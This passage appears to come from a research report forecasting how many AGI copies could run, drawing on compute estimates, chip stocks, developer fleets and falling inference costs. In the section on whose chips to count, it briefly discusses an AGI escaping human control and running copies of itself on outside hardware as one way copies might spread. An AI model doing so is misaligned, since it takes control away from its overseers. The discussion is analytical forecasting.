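That claim is too strong, at least for reliability. A model can finish a long software task only if it avoids or corrects mistakes. In METR's tests, the length of task that models complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved about three quarters of the software engineering tasks in DeepSeek's tests.

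The sceptics have a better case on learning. Language models still need to train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they generally don't update their weights as they work. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a model's error rate stays the same throughout a task, while people improve at a step after failing it and often succeed eventually. Longer contexts and written notes give models some of this ability, but Claude Opus 5 still failed almost half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

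Neither side has a decisive result yet. Most of the evidence for language models comes from software, where a program can check the answer, while founding a billion-dollar company involves years of work that no program can score. In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to his essay, defending its argument with his later work on algorithmic progress. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that if AGI arrived before 2035, there was a 65% chance that developers would reach it mainly by scaling language models. He put the chance at perhaps 30% for superintelligence, and said he had not thought either number through carefully.

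If Greenblatt's 65% is right, language models are the natural basis for a central estimate of the first AGI population. There is still about a one-in-three chance that the first AGI has a different cost structure, so a range based only on language models is too narrow.

### Emulating a brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain in software by scanning its structure and simulating its parts. Its developers would not need to know why the brain works, but without that knowledge they could not tell which details were safe to leave out.

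*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain. The estimate depends almost entirely on the level of detail, and the table shows four of the paper's levels. The last two columns are original calculations based on the H100's full rated 8-bit speed and the cluster from Stewart Hunter and Taylor's Method 3, which performs 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Both columns are generous to emulation, because simulations often need more than 8-bit precision and never reach a chip's full speed.

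| What the emulation simulates | FLOP/s per copy | H100s per copy | Copies on Method 3's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 0.5 | 23 million |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 500 | 23,000 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 5 million | 2 |
| Chemical concentrations within each neuron as well | 10^25 | 5 billion | 0.002 |

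In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need one of the last three levels. Depending on the level, the cluster could then run between zero and 23,000 emulations at full speed. The most detailed level in the roadmap simulates single molecules and needs 10^43 FLOP/s.

Existing simulations suggest that even the second level requires a lot of computing power. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu et al., 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple spiking neurons, about as many as a person has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. It used 14,012 GPUs and ran much slower than a real brain. The simulation reproduced some patterns seen in brain scans, but it did not think, because nobody knows how a person's synapses are connected or how strong they are.

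These figures are far above Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s because an emulation also computes everything the brain does that doesn't affect thought. Similarly, a near-perfect emulator of an old games console needs a far faster computer than a rough one.

If the first AGI were a brain emulation, the cost of running it might fall unusually far, because researchers could switch off or simplify one part at a time and check whether the emulated person still worked normally. Byrnes says his estimate could be wrong if the first AGI were an over-detailed brain simulation, but he gives this little weight because he thinks someone would find the essential part within three years. The savings could take longer if they required knowledge of the brain that researchers still lacked, and experiments on an emulated person would raise ethical objections.

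### World models

LeCun's alternative to language models is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change and what an action would do. It makes these predictions in its own compressed representation, so it doesn't have to generate every word or pixel. To act, the system imagines the results of several possible actions and picks the best. The cost of a copy is then roughly:

> cost per copy = computation per prediction × predictions per decision × decisions per second

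The model itself can be small. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues described in 2025, has about a billion parameters and learned mostly from video. To choose each movement of a robot arm, it tested 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, which took about 16 seconds. A model that predicted full video images took about four minutes. A robot deciding once per second would need about 16 times as much hardware, or a way to consider fewer actions.

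V-JEPA 2 does nothing close to professional work, so its cost can't be used to estimate the cost of an AGI. A world model that planned a research project would have to predict much more than an arm's movement, though it could also make decisions less often. As with language models that reason at length, most of the cost might come from thinking about each decision, in which case the AI population would be smaller if the copies did hard jobs than if they did easy ones.

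### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout. They store each connection's strength next to the circuit that uses it and compute only when a signal arrives. This avoids the wait to fetch data from memory, which limits GPUs, and could save a lot of energy.

The largest neuromorphic systems are much smaller than a human brain. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses up to 2,600 watts. Matching a brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of these machines and 2 megawatts, 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Intel says the system can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain. If the machines could take turns running different copies, each human-speed copy would need about 100 kilowatts. These estimates leave out communication between the machines.

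Byrnes thinks energy hardly matters for the cost of running one copy. In a reply to Cannell, he calculates that a chip using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 per hour in electricity, much less than a minimum wage. But energy matters a great deal for a large population, because at that power (20 kilowatts per copy), 100 million copies would use 2 terawatts, more than half of the world's average electricity generation.

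If Byrnes is right about the brain's computing power, GPUs may already be efficient enough. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so if it ran 20 copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each, each copy would use 35 watts, less than twice as much as a brain. If each copy needed 100 GB, the chips' memory would become the limit and each copy would need about 875 watts. Neuromorphic hardware would help most if memory were the limit, or if brain-like software ran as badly on GPUs as Cannell expects.

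AGI that ran on neuromorphic chips would change how the AI population grows. A GPU can read one set of weights for hundreds of copies of a language model, which makes those copies cheap to run. A neuromorphic chip stores its weights in the circuits that do the computing, so running a second copy at the same time would usually require a second set of hardware.

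## How much hardware there is to run copies on

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with about the computing power of 20 million H100s. OpenAI, probably the developer with the most, was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A forecaster who counts everyone's chips will therefore get roughly ten times as many copies as one who counts only OpenAI's. Architecture also affects the supply, because it determines which chips can run a copy and how much a developer can afford to pay for them.

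### The world's stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six months. The stock roughly tripled in 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chips. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, they would add about 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to just over 50 million. Google's TPUs, the main alternative to Nvidia's chips, contributed 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

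Chip makers rarely publish sales volumes, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's by dividing its revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. The model estimates that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.5 million of the next, called Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive said the figures were 4 million and 3 million. There is much less evidence for Amazon's chips. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the cost of running a copy.

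### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025. The last column is an original calculation based on an assumed 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
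| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together used 38% of the running stock, or about half if only 12 million were running. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

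OpenAI's figure is the best supported and is well above the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of digital workers. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

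The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, nearly three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are uncertain because Google and Meta also use chips for other products, and Google rents chips to customers.

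These numbers were out of date by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. If OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it would end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents.

### Whose chips to count

Stewart Hunter and Taylor assume that a developer will run its AGI on about as much hardware as it used for training. They argue that a company in fierce competition for chips would struggle to get computing power it had not built itself. A government might refuse, for security reasons, to put its AGI on outside servers. If several projects reach AGI, Stewart Hunter and Taylor multiply the population by the number of projects.

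Their assumption about companies doesn't fit today's market, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The size of a training run is also a poor guide to how much hardware its developer uses. In June 2025, the largest single data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, less than a fifth of what OpenAI was using six months later.

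Byrnes, commenting on their post, thinks the developer's own chips matter for a few months at most. He lists four ways in which copies could spread to most of the world's hardware:

- The AGI escapes human control and runs copies of itself elsewhere.
- Someone leaks or steals the software.
- Other companies work out how to build the same thing.
- The developer earns so much from its AGI that it can outbid every other customer for cloud computing.

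If two companies have AGI, he adds, they will bid against each other for the cloud company's chips, which will run AGIs whichever bidder wins. To estimate the AGI population, he would divide all the world's computing power, including consumer PCs, by 10^14 FLOP/s. He thinks the early period matters only if the developer uses it to change what happens afterwards, for example by making the world safe from out-of-control AGIs. He doubts that even millions of obedient AGIs could do that.

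Another commenter objects that customers take time to decide to buy and that cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to others. By the time a developer could outbid the rest of the world, AGI would already have transformed the economy. In the first round of buying, the developer might get only a small fraction of the world's chips, though even that could run a lot of copies. A tenth of the world's chips that OpenAI was not using at the end of 2025 would have increased its fleet by about 80%.

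Stewart Hunter and Taylor also think the early period could last longer than Byrnes expects, because progress might stall at human level, governments might halt development, or developers might hold back because of their own safety commitments. Byrnes replies that a stall or a government halt would not stop a thief, and probably would not stop the developer from renting more chips to run the AGI it already had. He concedes that safety commitments might, with luck, help with both. Stewart Hunter and Taylor answer that a barely general AI would be less likely to escape, and that a pause might cover every company near the frontier.

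A developer can rent chips from a competitor, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion per year. Epoch AI reports that this is more than Anthropic spent on computing in the previous year, and that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of 2026. But Anthropic's larger deals with Amazon and Google will take years to deliver in full. A developer would also have only a few owners to negotiate with, since five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Four of the five also have AI divisions developing their own large models, and Google's and Meta's appear to be the most advanced.

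It seems reasonable to count the developer's whole fleet in the first months after AGI arrives, and a growing share of the world's chips after that. The choice between the two will matter less if AGI comes later. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's stock triples, which would give them about 80% within five years.

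### An expensive AGI gets fewer chips

Byrnes's argument about outbidding other customers depends on the cost of a copy. Suppose an AGI does work for which people earn $50 per hour, and an H100 rents for $2 per hour. The developer breaks even if it takes 25 H100s to do the work of one person. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s and enough of them fit in memory, one H100 can run 20 copies at full rated speed, and the developer could pay hundreds of times the current rent. If each copy needs 1,000 GPUs to itself, as Cannell's argument implies for copies that learn separately, an hour of work costs $2,000, and the developer could afford to rent more chips only for exceptionally valuable jobs.

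A more expensive architecture reduces the population in two ways, because each copy needs more hardware and the developer can afford less of it. Comparing wages with hardware rents is crude, since wages would fall as AGIs took on more work and rents would rise as developers bid for chips. A government might also pay to run copies at a loss.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

Counting hardware in H100-equivalents means comparing chips by their rated 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy. If memory limits the number of copies, memory capacity or bandwidth would be a better measure. The table compares several chips with an H100 on each measure, using manufacturers' specifications.

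| Chip | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

For most of these chips, the choice of measure changes the total by less than a factor of two. The H20 is the exception because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with American export rules but left it plenty of memory. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. By arithmetic speed, they are equivalent to 150,000 H100s, but for a system that spends its time reading memory, they would be equivalent to 1.2 million. China's share of the hardware could therefore be much larger for some kinds of AGI than in the usual figures.

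A new kind of algorithm could cause a much bigger error. If brain-like networks ran at less than 0.2% of an H100's rated speed, as Cannell's objection implies, 16 million H100-equivalents would do less useful arithmetic than 32,000 H100s running at full speed.

Moving to different chips could be difficult too. Nvidia's chips provide just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. All of them are good at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which suits transformers and most other neural networks. But a developer whose AGI used unusual operations would have to write efficient software for each type of chip, and might at first be able to run copies only on Nvidia's.

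More specialised chips give up flexibility for speed. Groq's inference chip keeps a model's weights in fast memory on the chip. Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, an anonymous benchmarking page, lists that memory as about 230 MB, with a bandwidth of roughly 80 TB per second, 24 times the H100's. A 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would have to be spread over about 300 of these chips. That can work well for a language model whose weights are shared by many copies, but if every copy had 10 GB of private knowledge, each would need more than 40 chips to itself. A chip with the transformer's operations built into its circuits would be even riskier, because it might add nothing to the supply if AGI worked differently.

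### Gaming cards

Epoch AI's totals leave out gaming cards, which could matter if Byrnes is right that a copy fits on one. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, about 30% as much as an H100, so ten million such cards would have as much memory as 3 million H100s. If each copy needed 10 GB, the ten million cards could hold 20 million copies, and the 16 million H100-equivalents in data centres could hold about 130 million, assuming each H100-equivalent has 80 GB.

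Gaming cards would therefore add less to the total than one might expect, unless there were many tens of millions with enough memory. They would make a bigger difference to who could run an AGI. A government can watch a few hundred large data centres but would find it very hard to keep leaked software off gaming PCs.

Large models are hard to run on these machines. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need about 30 cards, including some memory for caches. If the cards were in different homes and each transfer over the internet took 20 milliseconds, one token would take 0.6 seconds to pass through all of them. A copy would then write fewer than two tokens per second, compared with the human pace of 10. The cards could run many slow copies at once, but whenever an owner switched off a PC, every copy that depended on it would stop until another machine took over.

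### Price, memory and power

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% per year. The latest generation improved somewhat faster. By its price estimates, an H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024, while a GB200 costs $33,000 to $42,000 and does 2.5 times as much arithmetic. The price per H100-equivalent therefore fell by nearly half, to about $15,000, and the price per gigabyte of memory fell by about 43%.

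Over longer periods, chips' memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than their arithmetic speed. Longterm Wiki reproduces an older Epoch AI finding that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. If those rates held for five years, a forecast in H100-equivalents would overstate the hardware supply for copies limited by bandwidth by almost a factor of two. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's article, claims that arithmetic speed grew at least 56-fold between Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its new Rubin chips, while bandwidth grew 11-fold. Part of that difference probably comes from the move to smaller number formats, which also reduce how many bytes a chip has to read.

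Other evidence suggests that the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth has stopped growing, at least for now. The GB200 improved on the H100 by about the same factor in both, and Pope described the ratio between them as fairly stable. Epoch AI even found that capacity for agentic inference has grown faster than 8-bit arithmetic. Its index also accounts for communication between chips, which is much faster in newer racks. For an AGI that works like today's agents, H100-equivalents may therefore understate how quickly the supply is growing.

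Memory could still become the scarcer resource. Memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand from AI companies since late 2025, and the shortage has spread to ordinary server memory. According to SemiAnalysis, long agent conversations fill the chips' own memory, so operators have to move caches to ordinary memory and solid-state drives. The shortage would affect this workaround too. By Epoch AI's estimate, 100 GB of extra high-bandwidth memory adds about $6,000 to the price of a chip. At that price, 100 million copies with 100 GB of private knowledge each would need $600 billion of memory.

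Electricity is another possible limit. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. Newer chips need less power per copy. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,450 watts for an H100 in a server and 830 watts per H100-equivalent for a GB200. But companies have been adding chips faster than efficiency has improved. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

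### Forecasts to 2030

In their Method 4, Stewart Hunter and Taylor assume that one company has 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a figure they take from Epoch AI's projections. That is 59 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI could reach it by the end of 2030 if its computing capacity grew 2.3-fold per year, and that capacity has recently grown about fourfold per year.

OpenAI's plans are consistent with that path. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and computing power per watt improves by a third each year, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. It would then need to grow only about 1.7-fold per year to reach 102 million.

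The bigger question is whether the world will make enough chips. The next table starts from just over 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 and about $1 trillion of spending that year. It assumes performance per dollar improves by 30% per year. The calculations are original to this report and ignore chips wearing out.

| Spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | World stock at end of 2030 | 102 million as a share |
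|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | $1 trillion | 320 million | 32% |
| Grows 30% per year | $2.9 trillion | 640 million | 16% |
| Grows enough to continue the 2.5-fold trend in sales | $14 trillion | 2.2 billion | 5% |

In the last row, AI spending in 2030 would exceed a tenth of today's world economic output. Epoch AI argues that spending could grow that much only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Even keeping spending flat would be demanding, because AI investment takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out. Still, one company could plausibly have 102 million H100-equivalents if it gets between a sixth and a third of the world's chips.

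Powering 102 million H100-equivalents would be hard. They would draw 84 gigawatts at the GB200's efficiency, or about 26 gigawatts if efficiency improved by a third each year from the level of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. Epoch AI extrapolated in 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, so the company would need at least three sites of that size.

A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could leave the world with far less hardware than any row of the table. Stewart Hunter and Taylor point out that the AI population would then depend on the chips already installed. With just over 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, the population could still be large if each copy needed little computing power, but it would shrink as the chips wore out. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years.

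## How fast the cost of a copy falls

A developer can run more copies on the same chips if better software makes each copy cheaper. Forecasters often judge how fast this happens from falling AI prices, but they mix up three quantities:

- the price per token, which is what customers pay for a given amount of text
- the price of a fixed task, which is the lowest cost at which any model gets a given result, such as a certain score on a test
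- the cost of running the best model of the day on that test

The price of a token and the price of a task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to get that score. In December, GPT-5.2 generated about 5 million. Each token cost about three times as much, but the total cost was roughly a third of o4-mini's.

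The price of a fixed task is the best guide to the number of human-equivalents because it reflects both the cost per token and the number of tokens the task takes.

### Token prices

Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate depended heavily on the performance level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) gives the range of Epoch AI's results as 10-fold to 1,000-fold per year. Epoch AI has since called this evidence less than ideal, because it leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models write and because developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks.

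*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given capability fell by about 40% per year, so a dollar bought about 1.7 times as many tokens of the same quality each year. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The estimated price of a given capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

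The two estimates differ partly because Zhu's index covers models of every quality and price, while Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each performance level. A developer running its own copies would use the cheapest suitable model, so Zhu's average probably understates that developer's savings. But Zhu also shows that such estimates can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated rate of decline by more than half under two of the three statistical methods.

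The price customers pay per token depends on which models they choose. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. In the last month or so of that period, the share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from about 53% to 45%. A company that switches to a weaker model pays less per token, but the switch does not make a copy of the stronger model cheaper to run.

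### The price of a fixed task

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged per token. They estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. The cost fell about 5-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and about 12-fold per year on a set of competition mathematics problems. It also fell about 5-fold per year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

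In February 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost falls 5-fold to 10-fold per year. Its later, more detailed estimate, in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), is that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

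The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new. According to Roodman and Bye, it drops 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is in profit margins, and the developer's cost of running a copy falls more slowly than the price. A commenter on their article suggests that AI companies may also be selling below cost, in which case falling prices would partly reflect larger subsidies.

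Zhu's data do not confirm a fall in the price per completed task. Every interval in that part of the analysis includes zero, so the price could have fallen or risen. This is weak evidence against Roodman's result, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's dataset.

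All these tasks have answers that are easy to score. Another commenter points out that real work also involves retries, checking and human approval, and expects the full cost to fall much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere. The cost of a professional's work could therefore fall by less than the 13-fold drop in the cost of reaching a given test score.

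### The cost of the best model

The best model on each test gets more expensive to run, even as the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold per year. In their example, token prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

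On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. The cost of inference mattered much less in mathematics and software engineering. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved results in those two fields without directly making each run more expensive.

Cost per run also rises when models take on larger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes this from using more computation on the same job. A model that uses ten times as much computation on a project that would take a human ten times as long is no less efficient per hour of human work. The benchmarks in *The Price of Progress* have fixed questions, so larger tasks cannot explain the rise in cost there.

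A developer that always runs its newest model may therefore see its AI population stay level or shrink, even as older models become much cheaper to run. Depending on the work, a company might use a few copies of its best system for research and millions of copies of last year's for routine jobs. Epoch AI expects a similar split among customers if computing power becomes scarce, with some paying more for frontier models and most moving to smaller ones.

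### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Prices fall because of better chips, more competition and better algorithms, but only better algorithms let a fixed stock of hardware run more copies. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. Among the most cost-effective open models, the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell about 4.6-fold per year, or about 3-fold per year after adjusting for cheaper chips.

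That adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of computing falls by 30% per year, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% per year, which is a smaller change. Using Epoch AI's figure would leave a fall of about 3.5-fold per year. The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open models instead of only the most cost-effective ones, the price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold per year, which is less than cheaper chips alone would produce.

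Other estimates concern training. They measure how much less computing power a developer needs each year to train a model of a given quality, and they range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. The estimates differ mainly in what they hold fixed:

- About 3-fold per year, if quality means how well a model predicts text. This leaves out most of what developers gain from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.
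- About 6-fold, if quality means a score on a scale that combines many benchmarks. Such a score can reflect improvements in every stage of training.
- Between 16-fold and 60-fold, if the comparison is between an earlier leading model and the later model that matched it with the least training.

The highest estimates describe how fast developers catch up with a level others have already reached. A later developer can distill a larger model, and the estimates leave out the computing power that went into that model. They vary a lot with the choice of benchmark and models, so the exact numbers mean little. They are an even weaker guide to how quickly a developer with no larger model to distill could reach a new level.

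### Do training gains produce more copies?

A method that halves the cost of training a model does not necessarily halve the cost of running it. If a better training procedure makes the same model learn in half the time, the finished model still has the same number of parameters and needs the same amount of arithmetic per token. By contrast, a compressed cache can make copies with long contexts much cheaper to run but save little in training.

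Better training algorithms can also make copies cheaper to run, though by a smaller factor, because they let a developer build a smaller model. Under Chinchilla scaling, the best model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same quality with a tenth of the compute, the new model would have about a third as many parameters. The next table applies this rule to the training estimates, and its last column is this report's own calculation.

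| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Yearly fall in the cost of running a model of equal quality |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 60-fold | 7.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3-fold gain for inference, which is more than the 1.7-fold gain that a 3-fold training gain would produce. The difference could come from better serving software, distillation, or training small models for much longer than Chinchilla scaling recommends.

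The effect of a training gain on the number of copies also depends on whether it comes before or after AGI. If training becomes ten times more efficient before anyone has built an AGI, a developer can reach AGI with a cluster a tenth as large, and probably sooner. Each copy needs about a third as much computing power, so the smaller cluster runs about a third as many copies as the larger one would have run without the gain. If the same gain comes after AGI, the developer can retrain the model at a smaller size and run about three times as many copies on its existing chips. A forecaster who uses one training gain both to bring AGI forward and to reduce the cost of a copy tenfold counts most of it twice.

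*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. With a fixed stock of chips, greater efficiency is like adding more AI researchers, while greater capability only spreads the existing AI workforce over more tasks.

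In this model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each doubling of total research effort at least doubles AI's efficiency. Tadepalli combines Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that inference efficiency grew about 3.2-fold per year with three estimates for training, and gets 2.5-fold per year. AI companies' research staff grew about 2.4-fold per year over a similar period. Each doubling of total research effort therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the model requires.

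The result is close to the threshold and very uncertain. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress affected the outcome more than any other input. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could slow progress even if there were plenty of AI researchers.

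The comparison with staff numbers suggests that the trend depends on continued growth in research. If companies stopped adding researchers and AI did not make up for the lost growth, the cost of a copy would probably fall more slowly than it has.

### The contribution of new architectures

Much of the past gain may come from one change of architecture, the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and another group of colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models, which accounted for less than a factor of ten. Innovations they did not test added less than another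 factor of ten.

The researchers found most of the missing gain when they trained recurrent networks and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training compute, while many other innovations gave about the same saving at every size. Allowing for this, the researchers could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. These results are consistent with Byrnes's estimate that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018.

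An average yearly rate does not show how much the gains depend on scale. Developers of large models gained a great deal from the transformer because they were also building much larger clusters, while developers who kept training small models gained far less. A group that built a small AGI on ten chips could not assume that its costs would fall at the rate measured for frontier models.

An architecture that improves training can also add to the cost of running copies. The transformer, for example, replaced the recurrent network's fixed-size summary of earlier text with a cache that grows with the length of the text. Hybrids with linear attention bring back part of the older design to reduce this cost.

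The gain from mixtures of experts may also grow with scale, as the experiments by Tian and colleagues suggested. In price data from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixtures were the cheapest open models at most higher levels of accuracy, while dense models were cheapest at the lowest levels. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the architecture, because the mixtures were often newer and may also have had better training data.

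### An AGI that costs 1,000 times too much

Take the earlier break-even point of 25 H100s per copy, or $50 for an hour of work, as the budget. Suppose the first AGI needs 1,000 times as much, or 25,000 H100s and $50,000 per hour. A company with a million H100s could run 40 copies. The time it takes to reach the budget is:

> years = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The table gives the result for each trend, assuming that the rate stays constant.

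| Trend | Yearly improvement | Years to a 1,000-fold reduction | Includes cheaper chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token price at equal quality (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 13.5 | Yes |
| Combined efficiency estimate (Tadepalli) | 2.5-fold | 7.5 | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency in inference (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 6.3 | No |
| Price of a fixed task, low estimate (Epoch AI) | 5-fold | 4.3 | Yes |
| Training efficiency on combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 3.9 | No |
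| Price of a fixed task, high estimate (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 3.0 | Yes |
| Price of a fixed task (Roodman) | 13-fold | 2.7 | Yes |
| Training efficiency when catching up | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2.5 to 1.7 | No |

The two rows on training efficiency are optimistic because they are calculated as if the cost of running a copy falls by the same factor as the cost of training. Under the square-root rule, the cost of a copy would reach the budget in 7.7 years if training efficiency improved 6-fold a year, in 5.0 years at 16-fold, and in 3.4 years at 60-fold.

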